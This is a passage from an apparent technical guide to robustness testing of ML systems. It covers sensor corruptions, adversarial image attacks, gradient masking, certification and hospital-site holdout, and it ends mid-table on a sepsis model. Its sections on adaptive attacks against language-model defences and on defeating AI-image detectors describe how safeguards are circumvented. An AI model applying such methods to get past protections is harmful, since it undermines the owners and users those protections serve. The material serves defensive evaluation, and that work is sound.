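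Simulated rooms seem to predict speech recognisers' average error rates fairly well. Saini and colleagues compared measured and simulated versions of one office with three wall treatments, and word error rates averaged 29.0% in the measured versions and 27.7% in the simulated ones. For less robust recognisers, the two differed by as much as 12.7 percentage points. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator, and they tested only one office, so the results may not apply to very different spaces, such as a ferry's engine room.

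Telephone systems compress speech and usually remove everything above about 3.4 kHz, including much of the sound that distinguishes "s" from "f". As with camera effects, the order of effects matters, so the tester should add room echo and background noise before compression.

Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, recorded 90 people reading banking questions and then degraded the recordings. The average word error rate was 6.0% on clean speech, 9.8% with reverberation, 11.8% with noise, 12.9% with telephone compression and 20.0% with other people talking. They also compared four accent groups under these conditions. A version of the recogniser Qwen3-ASR that processes speech in one-second pieces had a word error rate of 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for everyone else. When the same model received whole recordings, its rate for Scottish speakers was 11.4%,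 so the accent alone doesn't explain the higher error rate.

Reliable accent results require many speakers as well as many recordings. The Scottish group contributed about 685 recordings from 23 people, or about 30 each. If errors by the same speaker have a correlation of 0.1 (an illustrative value), the earlier correction for clustered samples reduces these to the equivalent of about 176 independent recordings. The "other British" group had about 20 speakers across several accents, including Northern Irish, Welsh and Yorkshire, so its score is weak evidence of performance on any one of them.

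The word error rate also treats all words alike. Turning "60 days" into "16 days" is only one wrong word, but Haq and colleagues found that the assistant then confidently adds up spending over the wrong period. Word error rate was still a good guide for choosing a recogniser, as it had a correlation of −0.93 with the share of correct requests to the bank's software. But the port should score berth numbers, distances and boat names separately, because these words determine where the ferry looks.

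### Tables and time series

Suppose another of the port's models uses a table of wind, tide and boat positions to predict which moored boats will break loose. Corrupting the table doesn't change the right answer, provided the record of which boats broke loose came from somewhere else. But the corrupted rows must still describe conditions that could occur. If a program adds separate random noise to the average wind speed and the strongest gust speed, some rows will have a strongest gust that is slower than the average wind.

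A common test for tables deletes entries at random. *FlagGAM* (2026) describes deleting 25% or 50% of the test entries, and a second test that adds noise with half of a column's standard deviation. *Data Language Models* (2026) reports deleting up to 70% of entries across 15 datasets. It measures performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The score of XGBoost, a widely used model built from decision trees, fell from 0.924 to 0.642 when the testers filled each gap with the column's average. The paper promotes a competing model, and XGBoost can handle missing values without having them filled in, so the comparison probably understates how well XGBoost can perform.

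Random deletion is also the mildest case. Whether an entry is missing may instead depend on another column, such as boat size when small boats carry no position transmitter, or on the missing value itself. The last case is dangerous because if an anemometer breaks in the strongest gales, the software fills in an average wind of 6 m/s during a 25 m/s storm. The port should test for this by deleting the highest wind readings and checking whether the model still gives a warning.

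**Changed units.** A new weather station may report wind speed in knots where the old one used metres per second. A wind of 20 m/s then appears as 39, which a range check might catch, but a wind of 10 m/s appears as 19, which looks normal. A tester can multiply the column by 1.94 and check whether the system detects the change or its predictions change. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) includes this kind of rescaling among its table corruptions, along with replacing categories with "unknown".

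**Delayed records.** Historical data are often more complete than they were at the time, because late readings have since filled the gaps. The tester should rebuild each row using only the readings that had arrived by the time the model would have made its prediction. If the tide is rising by 1 metre an hour and the latest available reading is 30 minutes old, the model's input is half a metre too low.

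**Sensor drift.** Adding random noise to readings is a poor way to simulate a sensor that slowly loses its calibration, because averaging reduces random errors but doesn't remove drift. Suppose a port's water-level gauge has independent errors of 12 cm. The average of 36 readings is typically within about 2 cm of the truth, but if the gauge has drifted by 12 cm, the average is still 12 cm off. To simulate drift, the tester can add a growing offset to the readings until the model misses its pass mark. If that happens at 8 cm and the gauge drifts by up to 1 cm a month, the port should recalibrate it more often than every eight months.

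### Infrared, radar and lidar

Image filters designed for visible light imitate changes in that light, so many of them are meaningless for other sensors. A thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects give off and works without daylight, so darkening its picture doesn't imitate night. A boat is hard to detect in a thermal picture when it is nearly the same temperature as the water, so a useful severity scale is the difference between the two in degrees.

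Thermal cameras also usually display temperature in false colours. Switching from one colour scheme to another leaves every object in the image in place, which makes it a natural invariance test. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) included such switches in about 55,000 questions on thermal images and found that they made vision-language models perform worse. The 25 models tested were also unreliable when a question required a temperature. Some gave normal human body temperature, apparently without reading it from the image.

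Other results on thermal images look much better. In *Thermo-VL* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 83.0% of questions correctly with colour images, 86.3% with thermal images and 76.3% with both. The three sets contain different numbers of questions, so these figures don't measure the effect of changing the sensor. But they suggest that a model trained mostly on colour images can answer many questions about thermal ones, perhaps because people and cars keep their shapes. If so, the model may be able to find a boat but not judge whether its engine is overheating.

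Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Its output is a set of points in space, so pixel filters don't apply to it. Fog weakens the pulse on the way out and again on the way back. With visibility of 1 km, the boat that kept 46% of its contrast for a camera at 200 metres would return about 21% as much laser light as in clear air. At 800 metres, it would return only 0.2%. Fog droplets also reflect some of the light, so a realistic test removes distant points and adds false ones nearby.

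A typical harbour radar uses waves a few centimetres long, which pass through fog almost unaffected. Waves on the water and heavy rain cause false echoes, other radars interfere, and a signal that bounces off a harbour wall can make a boat appear in two places. Blurring the radar picture imitates none of these effects. Testers should alter the raw signal if they can get it, because the radar's own software removes some false echoes before it draws the picture. Otherwise, recordings made in bad conditions are better than image filters.

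### Separating model failures from conversion failures

Sometimes software converts the input from one type to another, such as speech to text, before the model receives it. When the answer is wrong, the tester needs to know whether the conversion lost information or the model failed on correctly converted input. The basic method is to rerun the same cases with a perfect conversion.

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, turned 1,500 written questions into synthetic speech, added noise, transcribed the result and gave the transcripts to a language model. Qwen2.5-32B answered 75.4% exactly right from the original text, 74.7% from transcripts of clean speech, 70.5% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB and 50.5% at −10 dB. The model missed 24.6% of the questions even with the original text, and converting them to speech and back at −10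 dB lowered accuracy by another 24.9 points. All the speech came from one synthetic voice, so accuracy on clean recordings would probably drop more with real speakers.

These are net figures, so they hide some conversion errors when a bad transcript occasionally leads to a right answer by luck. The tester should also compare results question by question. If the model answers a question correctly from the text but incorrectly from the transcript, the error probably came from the conversion. If it answers incorrectly from both, the model has failed, though the transcript may be bad too.

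The right remedy depends on what causes the errors. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of conversations between several speakers, correct transcripts raised the scores of some openly available models by 21 to 44 points. The hosted Gemini models gained at most 10.4 points and still failed 10–22% of the cases, so a better microphone would do little for them. Telling the language model that transcripts may be bad doesn't seem to help either. When Jung and Choi added a warning that the question might contain transcription errors, three of their four models scored slightly or clearly worse.

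When a text model outscores a different voice model, the gap may reflect the models' general ability as well as the switch to speech. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 completed 85% of customer-service tasks in text, while three voice systems completed 31–51% over a clear phone line. But GPT-4.1, an older text model that doesn't reason at length, completed only 54%, so much of the gap may come from GPT-5 being a stronger model. In the tasks that most systems passed with clear audio but failed under realistic conditions, reviewers traced 16 of 48 failures to mishearing and 16 to bad reasoning.

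Jung and Choi's comparison of transcription with a model that takes audio directly has a similar problem. On clean speech, the audio model scored 85.0 on a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, and a related text model scored 81.3 from transcripts. The text model scored only 81.9 with the original written questions, so transcription explains at most 0.6 of the 3.7-point difference. The difference grew to 11.2 points at −10 dB, and that growth is better evidence that direct audio helps in heavy noise.

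A perfect transcript isn't always a fair reference. *AUDITA* (2026) covers questions about sounds and music. In 13% of the errors, the model answered correctly from the audio but not from the transcript, often because there were no words to transcribe. Scoring can also fail. In *REMORA*'s tests, the recogniser wrote mixed Hindi and English speech in Latin letters while the reference text used the Devanagari script, so many correctly heard words counted as errors.

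The same checks work for thermal images. Suppose the port converts readings from −20 to 100 °C into 256 shades of grey, so that each shade covers about 0.47 °C. A hull that is 0.3 °C warmer than the water may then come out the same shade as the water. If the port instead uses the 256 shades for only 5 to 20 °C, each covers about 0.06 °C and the hull differs from the water by about five shades. If the model finds the boat only in the second picture, the conversion caused the failure. If people can see the boat in that picture and the model still misses it, the port needs to retrain or replace the model.

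## Testing against deliberate attacks

A corruption test covers conditions that a model will probably meet, so average accuracy across them is a sensible summary. An attacker needs only one change that works and may spend weeks looking for it. To estimate worst-case accuracy, the tester has to search for that change too, within written limits on what the attacker can do.

### Choosing a threat model

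These limits form the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and may change. For the port's boat alarm, the main choices are:

| Choice | Options | Examples at the port |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | any error, or one particular error | hide a boat, or cause so many false alarms that staff ignore them |
| Access | white-box (the model's internals) or black-box (only inputs and outputs) | a contractor with a copy of the model, or a boat owner who can hear the alarm |
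| Budget | size, area or number of changes | 8 brightness levels per pixel, or one printed sheet |
| Route | digital or physical | altering the video feed, or painting a hull |

The choices about the attacker have to be consistent with each other. An attacker who can alter every pixel of the port's video feed could simply replace the feed with yesterday's footage, so an attack using faint pixel noise is unlikely there. The test is still worth running because, as Brown and colleagues argued, it may expose weaknesses that random noise misses. The threat is realistic for a website that accepts uploaded pictures, because any user can alter every pixel before uploading.

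Testers often assume white-box access (access to the model's internals) even when the attacker probably won't have it. They do this because models can leak, and because attacks that use the internals are usually stronger, which makes the estimate of robustness more cautious. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) assumes white-box access for its public ranking of image classifiers under attack.

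The budget should be small enough that the right answer stays the same. A common choice lets each pixel value change by up to 8 levels out of 255, or ε = 8/255 when values run from 0 to 1. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient. The likelihood that anyone will attack the port is considered separately, when the port combines its results.

### Why random noise isn't enough

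As with the digit image earlier, changing each input in the direction of its weight's sign moves a weighted sum much further than random changes do. Suppose a boat alarm has 1,000 inputs with weights of +0.01 or −0.01 and goes off when the weighted sum is above zero. If each input changes by ε = 0.03, changes matched to the signs move the sum by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.3, while random changes typically move it by √1,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.0095.

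If an image of a boat scores 0.1, the matched change lowers the score to −0.2 and the alarm does not sound. A random change would have to be more than ten times its typical size to do the same, which happens less than once in 10²⁴ tries. A tester who tried a million random changes would find no failures and might well call the model robust, even though an attacker could fool it on the first attempt. Testing with random noise shows how the model handles a noisy sensor, not how it handles a deliberate attack.

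### Gradient attacks

In a neural network no single list of weights gives the best direction, but the gradient plays the same part. It shows how the model's loss, a number that grows as the model becomes less confident in the right answer, would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, takes one step in the worst direction:

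$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Here $L(x,y)$ is the loss on input $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient. Every pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down. The method needs only one gradient per image, but the gradient at the starting point can be a poor predictor of the loss a full ε away.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many smaller steps of size α and recalculating the gradient each time:

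$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for moving the image back inside the budget. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a random point inside the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient and move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Return any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the limit, and keep all values within the range of a valid image.
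4. Repeat, perhaps 100 times, and stop if the model errs.
5. If it never errs, start again from another random point.

With a budget of 8 levels and updates of 2 levels each, a pixel that starts at 100 can rise to 108 in four updates, and step 3 then holds it there.

The loss has to match the attacker's goal. To hide a boat, the port's tester would lower the model's score for that boat. To cause false alarms, the tester would start from images of empty water and raise the score for "boat" anywhere in them.

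If PGD fails on an image, a better attack might still succeed, so the model's accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy. How far the measured accuracy is above the worst case depends on how good the attack is.

### Queries and printed patches

A black-box tester cannot see the model's gradients but can estimate them if the model returns a score. The tester slightly changes one pixel value at a time and records how the score changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so estimating one gradient takes about 3,000 queries. Random search often needs fewer. The Square Attack changes square blocks of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error. The search takes longer if the model returns only "boat" or "no boat". Any result should state how many queries the tester allowed.

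The tester can also attack a similar model and try the resulting images on the model being tested. Croce and colleagues found that this works well between ordinary models, but images made to fool attack-resistant models rarely fool ordinary ones. A tester who used only an attack-resistant model for this could wrongly conclude that an ordinary model was safe.

For the port, printed patches are probably the most relevant attack. A patch replaces a small area of the scene with a pattern, which may be as bright and obvious as the attacker likes, so the budget is its area. The pattern has to work from many distances and angles, so the tester searches for one that raises the average loss over many simulated views:

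$$\max_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(t(x,q),y)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the pattern, and $t(x,q)$ is the scene with the pattern in it, under a randomly chosen distance, angle and lighting. Researchers call this averaging "expectation over transformation".

A simulated patch is only a first step, because printers can't reproduce every colour and wet vinyl reflects the sky. The tester should print the pattern, fix it to a boat and film it from the berth's own cameras. The tester should also film a plain sheet and a randomly patterned one of the same size as controls, because if a one-metre sheet hides a third of a small boat, the model may miss the boat whatever is on the sheet. The effect of the attack is the difference between the result for the attack pattern and the results for the controls.

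### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Testers used to choose their own attack settings, and the results were often too favourable. AutoAttack removes most of that choice by running four attacks in turn, each only on the images where the earlier attacks failed. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the last is the Square Attack, which needs no gradients. An image counts as correct only if all four fail. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, applied it to models from earlier papers. It gave lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 of 49 cases, and more than 30 in 8.

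The RobustBench documentation by Croce and colleagues shows that the choice of attack affects measured robustness, even for a well-behaved model. In a demonstration on 50 images, the same model classified 58% correctly under a simple PGD attack but 52% under a shortened AutoAttack with only two of its four parts. The PGD test therefore overstated the model's robustness.

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if somebody finds one. It accepts only classifiers that have generally non-zero gradients, produce output without randomness and don't run an optimisation for each input, because standard attacks are unreliable on others. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. In April 2026 the leader was a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered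 images and 73.71% under attack. An ordinary network in the same table scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. The highest entries that Croce and colleagues list for two harder datasets are 42.66% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 59.68% on ImageNet with half the budget.

The tables aren't a complete record of the field. None of the CIFAR-10 entries is newer than 2024, and RobustBench's ImageNet table doesn't include the model from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which claims to beat the earlier ImageNet record by 11.4 points. Small differences between papers may also come from shortcuts in testing. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested a fixed quarter of the CIFAR images and left out one of AutoAttack's four parts. Its scores were about 0.5% above the leaderboard's, which is enough to hide a real difference between neighbouring entries.

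Most of the leading models get their resistance from adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) estimated how much this reduces accuracy on unaltered images, known as clean accuracy. Compared with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design, clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower across 96 CIFAR-10 models and 8.5 points lower across 30 ImageNet models. The most robust models lose less, but a buyer who sees only "93% clean, 73% under attack" can't tell how much clean accuracy was lost to adversarial training.

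Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate in fog. Croce and colleagues found that a standard CIFAR-10 model classified 74.4% of images correctly in simulated fog at the highest severity, while three adversarially trained models classified only 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training did raise average accuracy across all the corruptions. But the port cares a great deal about fog, so it should repeat its corruption tests on any model that a supplier has adversarially trained.

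*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also criticises the benchmark. It reports that simple detectors flag AutoAttack's changes almost every time, and that the attack becomes weaker as image resolution rises. The resolution result is a good reason not to use a CIFAR-10 score to predict how a model will perform on large camera images. Detectability is a weaker criticism, because AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detectors, while a real attacker who knew about one would.

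### How a weak attack makes a model look safe

A developer can make gradient attacks fail without making the model harder to fool. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest of 16 shades. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Changes big enough to reach the next shade can still fool the model, but PGD can't find them. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can also happen by accident. If a model's raw scores are very large, the computer may round its confidence in the right answer to exactly 100%, which makes the loss and its gradient zero. To avoid this, one of AutoAttack's PGD versions uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

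Using too few steps has the same effect. Five steps of 1/255 from the original image can change a pixel by at most 5/255, so the attack cannot reach the edge of an 8/255 budget, even if the report states that budget.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Using adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence, they defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. If a defence includes a rounding step, for instance, the attacker can keep the rounding when running the model but leave it out when calculating the gradient.

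The same thing still happens near the top of the leaderboard. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, adds a component to an already robust model that blocks small variations in its internal signals. RobustBench gives these results for CIFAR-10, and its CIFAR-100 table gives the last row:

| Original model | Accuracy under attack, without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
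|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse seems to improve all three models by 1 to 2 points under AutoAttack, but none of the modified models beats its original under an attack that works around the component MeanSparse adds. Bunzel mistakenly calls the first MeanSparse model the most robust on CIFAR-10, citing its AutoAttack result of 75.28%.

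Several cheap checks can expose a weak attack:

| Check | Expected result if the attack works |
|---|---|
| Raise the budget to half the pixel range | accuracy falls to zero |
| Add more steps and restarts | accuracy barely changes |
| Compare PGD with a single step | PGD finds more errors |
| Compare white-box and black-box attacks | the white-box attack finds more errors |
| Try random noise of the same size | it fools the model on no image that the attack missed |
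| Reuse images that fool the model without its defence | they cause few extra errors |

The check with a large budget works because an attack that can change each pixel by up to half its range can turn any photograph plain grey, leaving nothing for a model to recognise. If the reported accuracy is still 40% at that budget, the attack is broken, and its results at smaller budgets can't be trusted either.

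Comparing white-box with black-box attacks showed that a defence called k-Winners-Take-All was weaker than reported. Its developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that the Square Attack, which ignores gradients, had caused much of the drop. When they ran it with 30 restarts, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever the Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks. Reusing attack images exposed a weakness in another defence, which adds a component based on differential equations to an existing network. Its accuracy is 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% when the tester also tries images made to fool the original network.

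Automated checks don't catch everything. RobustBench doesn't mark the MeanSparse results as potentially unreliable, so its warning apparently wasn't triggered. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated robustness-testing tool, reports that the tool's check for masked gradients caught 11 of 12 known cases. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as about 60%, and a new defence may mask gradients in a way that none of the 12 did. Someone who understands the defence, but ideally didn't build it, should still spend a few days trying to break it.

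### Fixed and adaptive attacks on language models

Testers of language models often use a fixed list of malicious prompts and report the share that succeed. This test is easy to rerun after every update, but it measures resistance to attacks that the developer could have seen in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and revises the attack after each failure.

Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers had skill, time and computing power that many real attackers lack, so the 90% figure doesn't predict how often attacks on a deployed system will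 succeed. But the results do show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list is poor evidence of security.

Part of the difference is the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures will usually do better than this. Testers should therefore report the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and whether the attacker could adapt.

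Even a tiny edit to a text can change the right answer, so text has no equivalent of ε = 8/255. The tester has to list the changes an attacker may make before worst-case accuracy has a clear definition. For the port's message reader, the list might allow changes to the text of the message but not to the system's instructions. The tester also has to run ordinary messages alongside the malicious ones, because a reader that treats everything as suspicious would resist every attack but ignore a real call for help.

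### AI-media detectors and platform processing

Adaptive testing can also account for changes to an input before it reaches the model. For example, social platforms shrink and compress almost everything people upload, and an attacker trying to fool a detector of AI-generated images knows this.

In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained two detectors to separate ordinary photographs from Stable Diffusion images. They then attacked the detectors using PGD with access to the detector's internals. The attack calculated each step by averaging over versions of the image that had gone through simulated resizing, compression and screenshot effects, as testers do for printed patches. It could change pixels by up to 16/255, and only within a strip across the top or bottom that covers 22% of the image height, roughly where a meme has its caption.

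Before the attack, one of the detectors separated generated images from real ones almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.996. When the attack used a change designed for each image, the AUC fell to 0.705, and the share of generated images that passed as real rose from 5.5% to 78%. A single change applied to many images was less effective, but 34.5% of the generated images still passed as real, and the AUC was 0.923.

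The 78% figure needs some caution. The researchers describe their dataset as balanced, so if 78% of the generated images pass as real, overall accuracy can't be above 61%, yet the paper gives 88.5% for the same test. A separate table for the same detector and strip, with confidence intervals, shows 35.6% of generated images passing and an AUC of 0.938. Those figures are consistent with the accuracy listed beside them, as are those for the single shared change. The attack clearly works, but the evidence better supports a success rate of about a third than one of three-quarters.

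The near-perfect starting performance may also overstate the detectors' ability. The real photographs come from a dataset of images only 96 pixels wide, which the researchers enlarged to 224, so the detectors may have learned partly to recognise enlarged pictures. In addition, every generated image came from one generator.

Budhkar and colleagues didn't test processed images without an attack, so their results don't show how much of the damage the attacker caused. Processing alone can lower a detector's accuracy considerably. When *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested compressed images without an attack, one detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real and on generated images) fell from 91.30% at the highest JPEG quality to 74.68% at quality 30. The balanced accuracy of the paper's proposed method fell only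 from 92.80% to 90.43%.

Light processing can weaken an attack. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compressed images after attacking them and found that the detectors did slightly better at quality 90 than with no compression, because the compression damaged the attacker's changes. Heavier compression made the detectors worse again. A tester who adds processing only after the attack may conclude that platforms offer some protection, but an attacker who plans for the processing can probably remove much of that protection.

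A full test needs separate scores for untouched images, processed images, attacked images, and images processed after an attack designed to withstand that processing. If a detector caught 95% of untouched fakes, 85% of processed ones and 40% of those attacked and then processed, the attack would account for 45 of the 55 percentage points lost and the processing for the other 10. The processing should be done by the real platform where possible. Budhkar and colleagues used approximations that PGD can calculate gradients through, and these may leave out things that real sites do.

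### Certificates from randomized smoothing

Testing a model with attacks cannot rule out a stronger attack. A certificate can do so for one input, by proving that no change within a stated size can alter the model's answer. The share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy for changes of that size, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

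Randomized smoothing can produce certificates for large networks because it needs only their outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The tester makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, and $p$ is above one half, then no change with a Euclidean size below

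$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which gives the point below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies. For $p = 0.9$ it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius $R$ is 0.64.

The tester never knows $p$ exactly, so they have to use a cautious estimate. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies agree, the 95% lower limit for $p$ is about 0.88, and the radius shrinks to about 0.60. The certificate then holds with 95% confidence.

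A radius of 0.64 allows only small changes to an image. Euclidean size combines the changes to all the pixels, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Spread evenly, a change of size 0.64 alters each value by less than half of one brightness level out of 255. On a CIFAR-10 image, it alters each value by about 3 levels, so this certificate doesn't cover the 8-level limit that RobustBench uses. It also gives no useful protection against a printed patch, since even a small patch usually exceeds the radius many times over.

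The guarantee applies to the majority vote, so the port would have to use the vote in operation. With 1,000 copies per image and ten images a second, the model would have to run 10,000 times a second. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to read, and accuracy on clean images usually drops. A certificate also proves only that the answer stays the same, so smoothing may certify a mistake, such as classifying a grey dinghy as a wave.

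### Formal verification

Formal verification proves a property from the network's calculations, without sampling. The simplest method passes ranges through the network. If a pixel can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the program works out the lowest and highest value each later quantity could take. If the lowest possible score for "boat" is still above the alarm threshold, no allowed change to the image can prevent the alarm.

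Ranges are quick to calculate but often too wide. Suppose two parts of a network both copy the same pixel and a later part subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but the program tracks only the range of each copy, 0.4 to 0.6, so it calculates a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the result. This extra width builds up from layer to layer, and the proof can fail even though the model is safe.

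Exact methods avoid the slack by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. If the allowed changes can make the input to each of 40 units either negative or positive, there are up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion. Good programs rule out most of them without checking each one, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of such units, and Croce and colleagues note that exact approaches don't scale to large enough models.

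The difficulty of verifying a network depends on the budget and the network's design as well as its number of parameters, so there is no single size limit. An international verification competition in 2022 included an image network with 138 million parameters, but some of the problems set for that network allowed only a single pixel to change. Larger budgets usually require much smaller networks, or networks trained to be easy to verify. Exact proofs for language models with billions of parameters appear to be well beyond current methods.

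RobustBench includes a five-layer network of the easily verified kind. Its developers proved that it classifies 32.24% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under every change up to 8/255, and it classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack. Its true worst-case accuracy must lie between these figures. The leader's worst-case accuracy is known far less precisely, because its 73.71% is only an upper bound. But the small network classifies just 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, so hardly anyone would choose to use it.

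A proof also covers only the property that was written down and the exact network that was checked. Fog is harder to write as a formula than a limit of 2 levels of change per pixel. The proof no longer applies if the supplier retrains the model or stores its weights with fewer digits to run it on a cheaper chip. The port could realistically ask for a proof about its small model that predicts from wind and tide which boats will break loose, such as a proof that a higher wind reading never lowers the predicted risk. For the camera model, it will probably have to rely on attacks and some smoothing certificates.

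## Testing across sites, time and hardware

Even without natural corruption or a deliberate attack, a model can lose accuracy when it is used at a new hospital, when conditions change after its training, or when an engineer installs it on a cheaper chip. Testers can often check for all three before release by changing how they split their data and which hardware they test on.

### Holding out whole sites

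Developers usually choose test examples at random from all their data. If the data come from three hospitals, the model trains on patients from all three and is tested on other patients from the same three. This is a sensible test if the model will only be used at those hospitals, but it is too easy if the model will be used at a fourth, because the model can score well by learning patterns specific to the original hospitals instead of signs of the disease.

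Suppose that pneumonia appears in 10% of the X-rays at hospital A, 20% at B and 70% at C, and that each hospital's scanner leaves a recognisable mark on its images. A model could ignore the lungs and use the mark to answer "no" for A and B and "yes" for C. It would be right on 90%, 80% and 70% of the images respectively, or 80% overall if each hospital contributes the same number of images. The marks would not help the model detect pneumonia at a fourth hospital.

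To expose this, the tester trains the model three times, leaving out a different hospital each time, and tests each version on the hospital it has never seen. The results (also invented) might be:

| Test hospital | Trained on all three | Trained on the other two | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 88% | 6 points |
| B | 91% | 85% | 6 points |
| C | 88% | 67% | 21 points |
| Mean | 91% | 80% | 11 points |

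A random split would report 91%, but 80% is a better guess for a new hospital.

Both columns use the same test patients, so the cases are equally hard in each. Suppose the model trained on A and B scored 93% on other patients from those hospitals, 26 points above its 67% at C. The move to a new hospital would account for 21 of those points. The other 5 would arise because C's patients are harder to diagnose, since even the model trained on C's images gets 88% of them right. The training sets should also be the same size, or part of the loss may come from training on less data.

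Results from three hospitals are weak evidence of how a model will perform at a fourth. The scores of 88%, 85% and 67% have a standard deviation of 11.4 points, and the usual 95% interval for their mean runs from about 52% to over 100%. Testing more patients from the same hospitals would hardly narrow this interval, because most of the variation is between hospitals. The tester should report the worst hospital's score as well as the mean, and try to get data from more sites.

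Related records have to stay in the same split. If one scan of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model may recognise the patient. The same applies to frames from one video clip or messages from one boat crew. Tuning also needs its own site, separate from the one held out for testing.

### The Epic sepsis model at other hospitals

An external validation tests a finished model on data from sites that took no part in building it. A well-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported a ROC-AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. (Guessing would score 0.5.)

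In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Their study and several later ones found that the model separated the two groups of patients poorly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found a ROC-AUC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). Over 99% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance, so 0.65 is a poor forecast for any one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

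One possible cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to help.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. To compare them, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score:

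| Health system | ROC-AUC | Alert threshold | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
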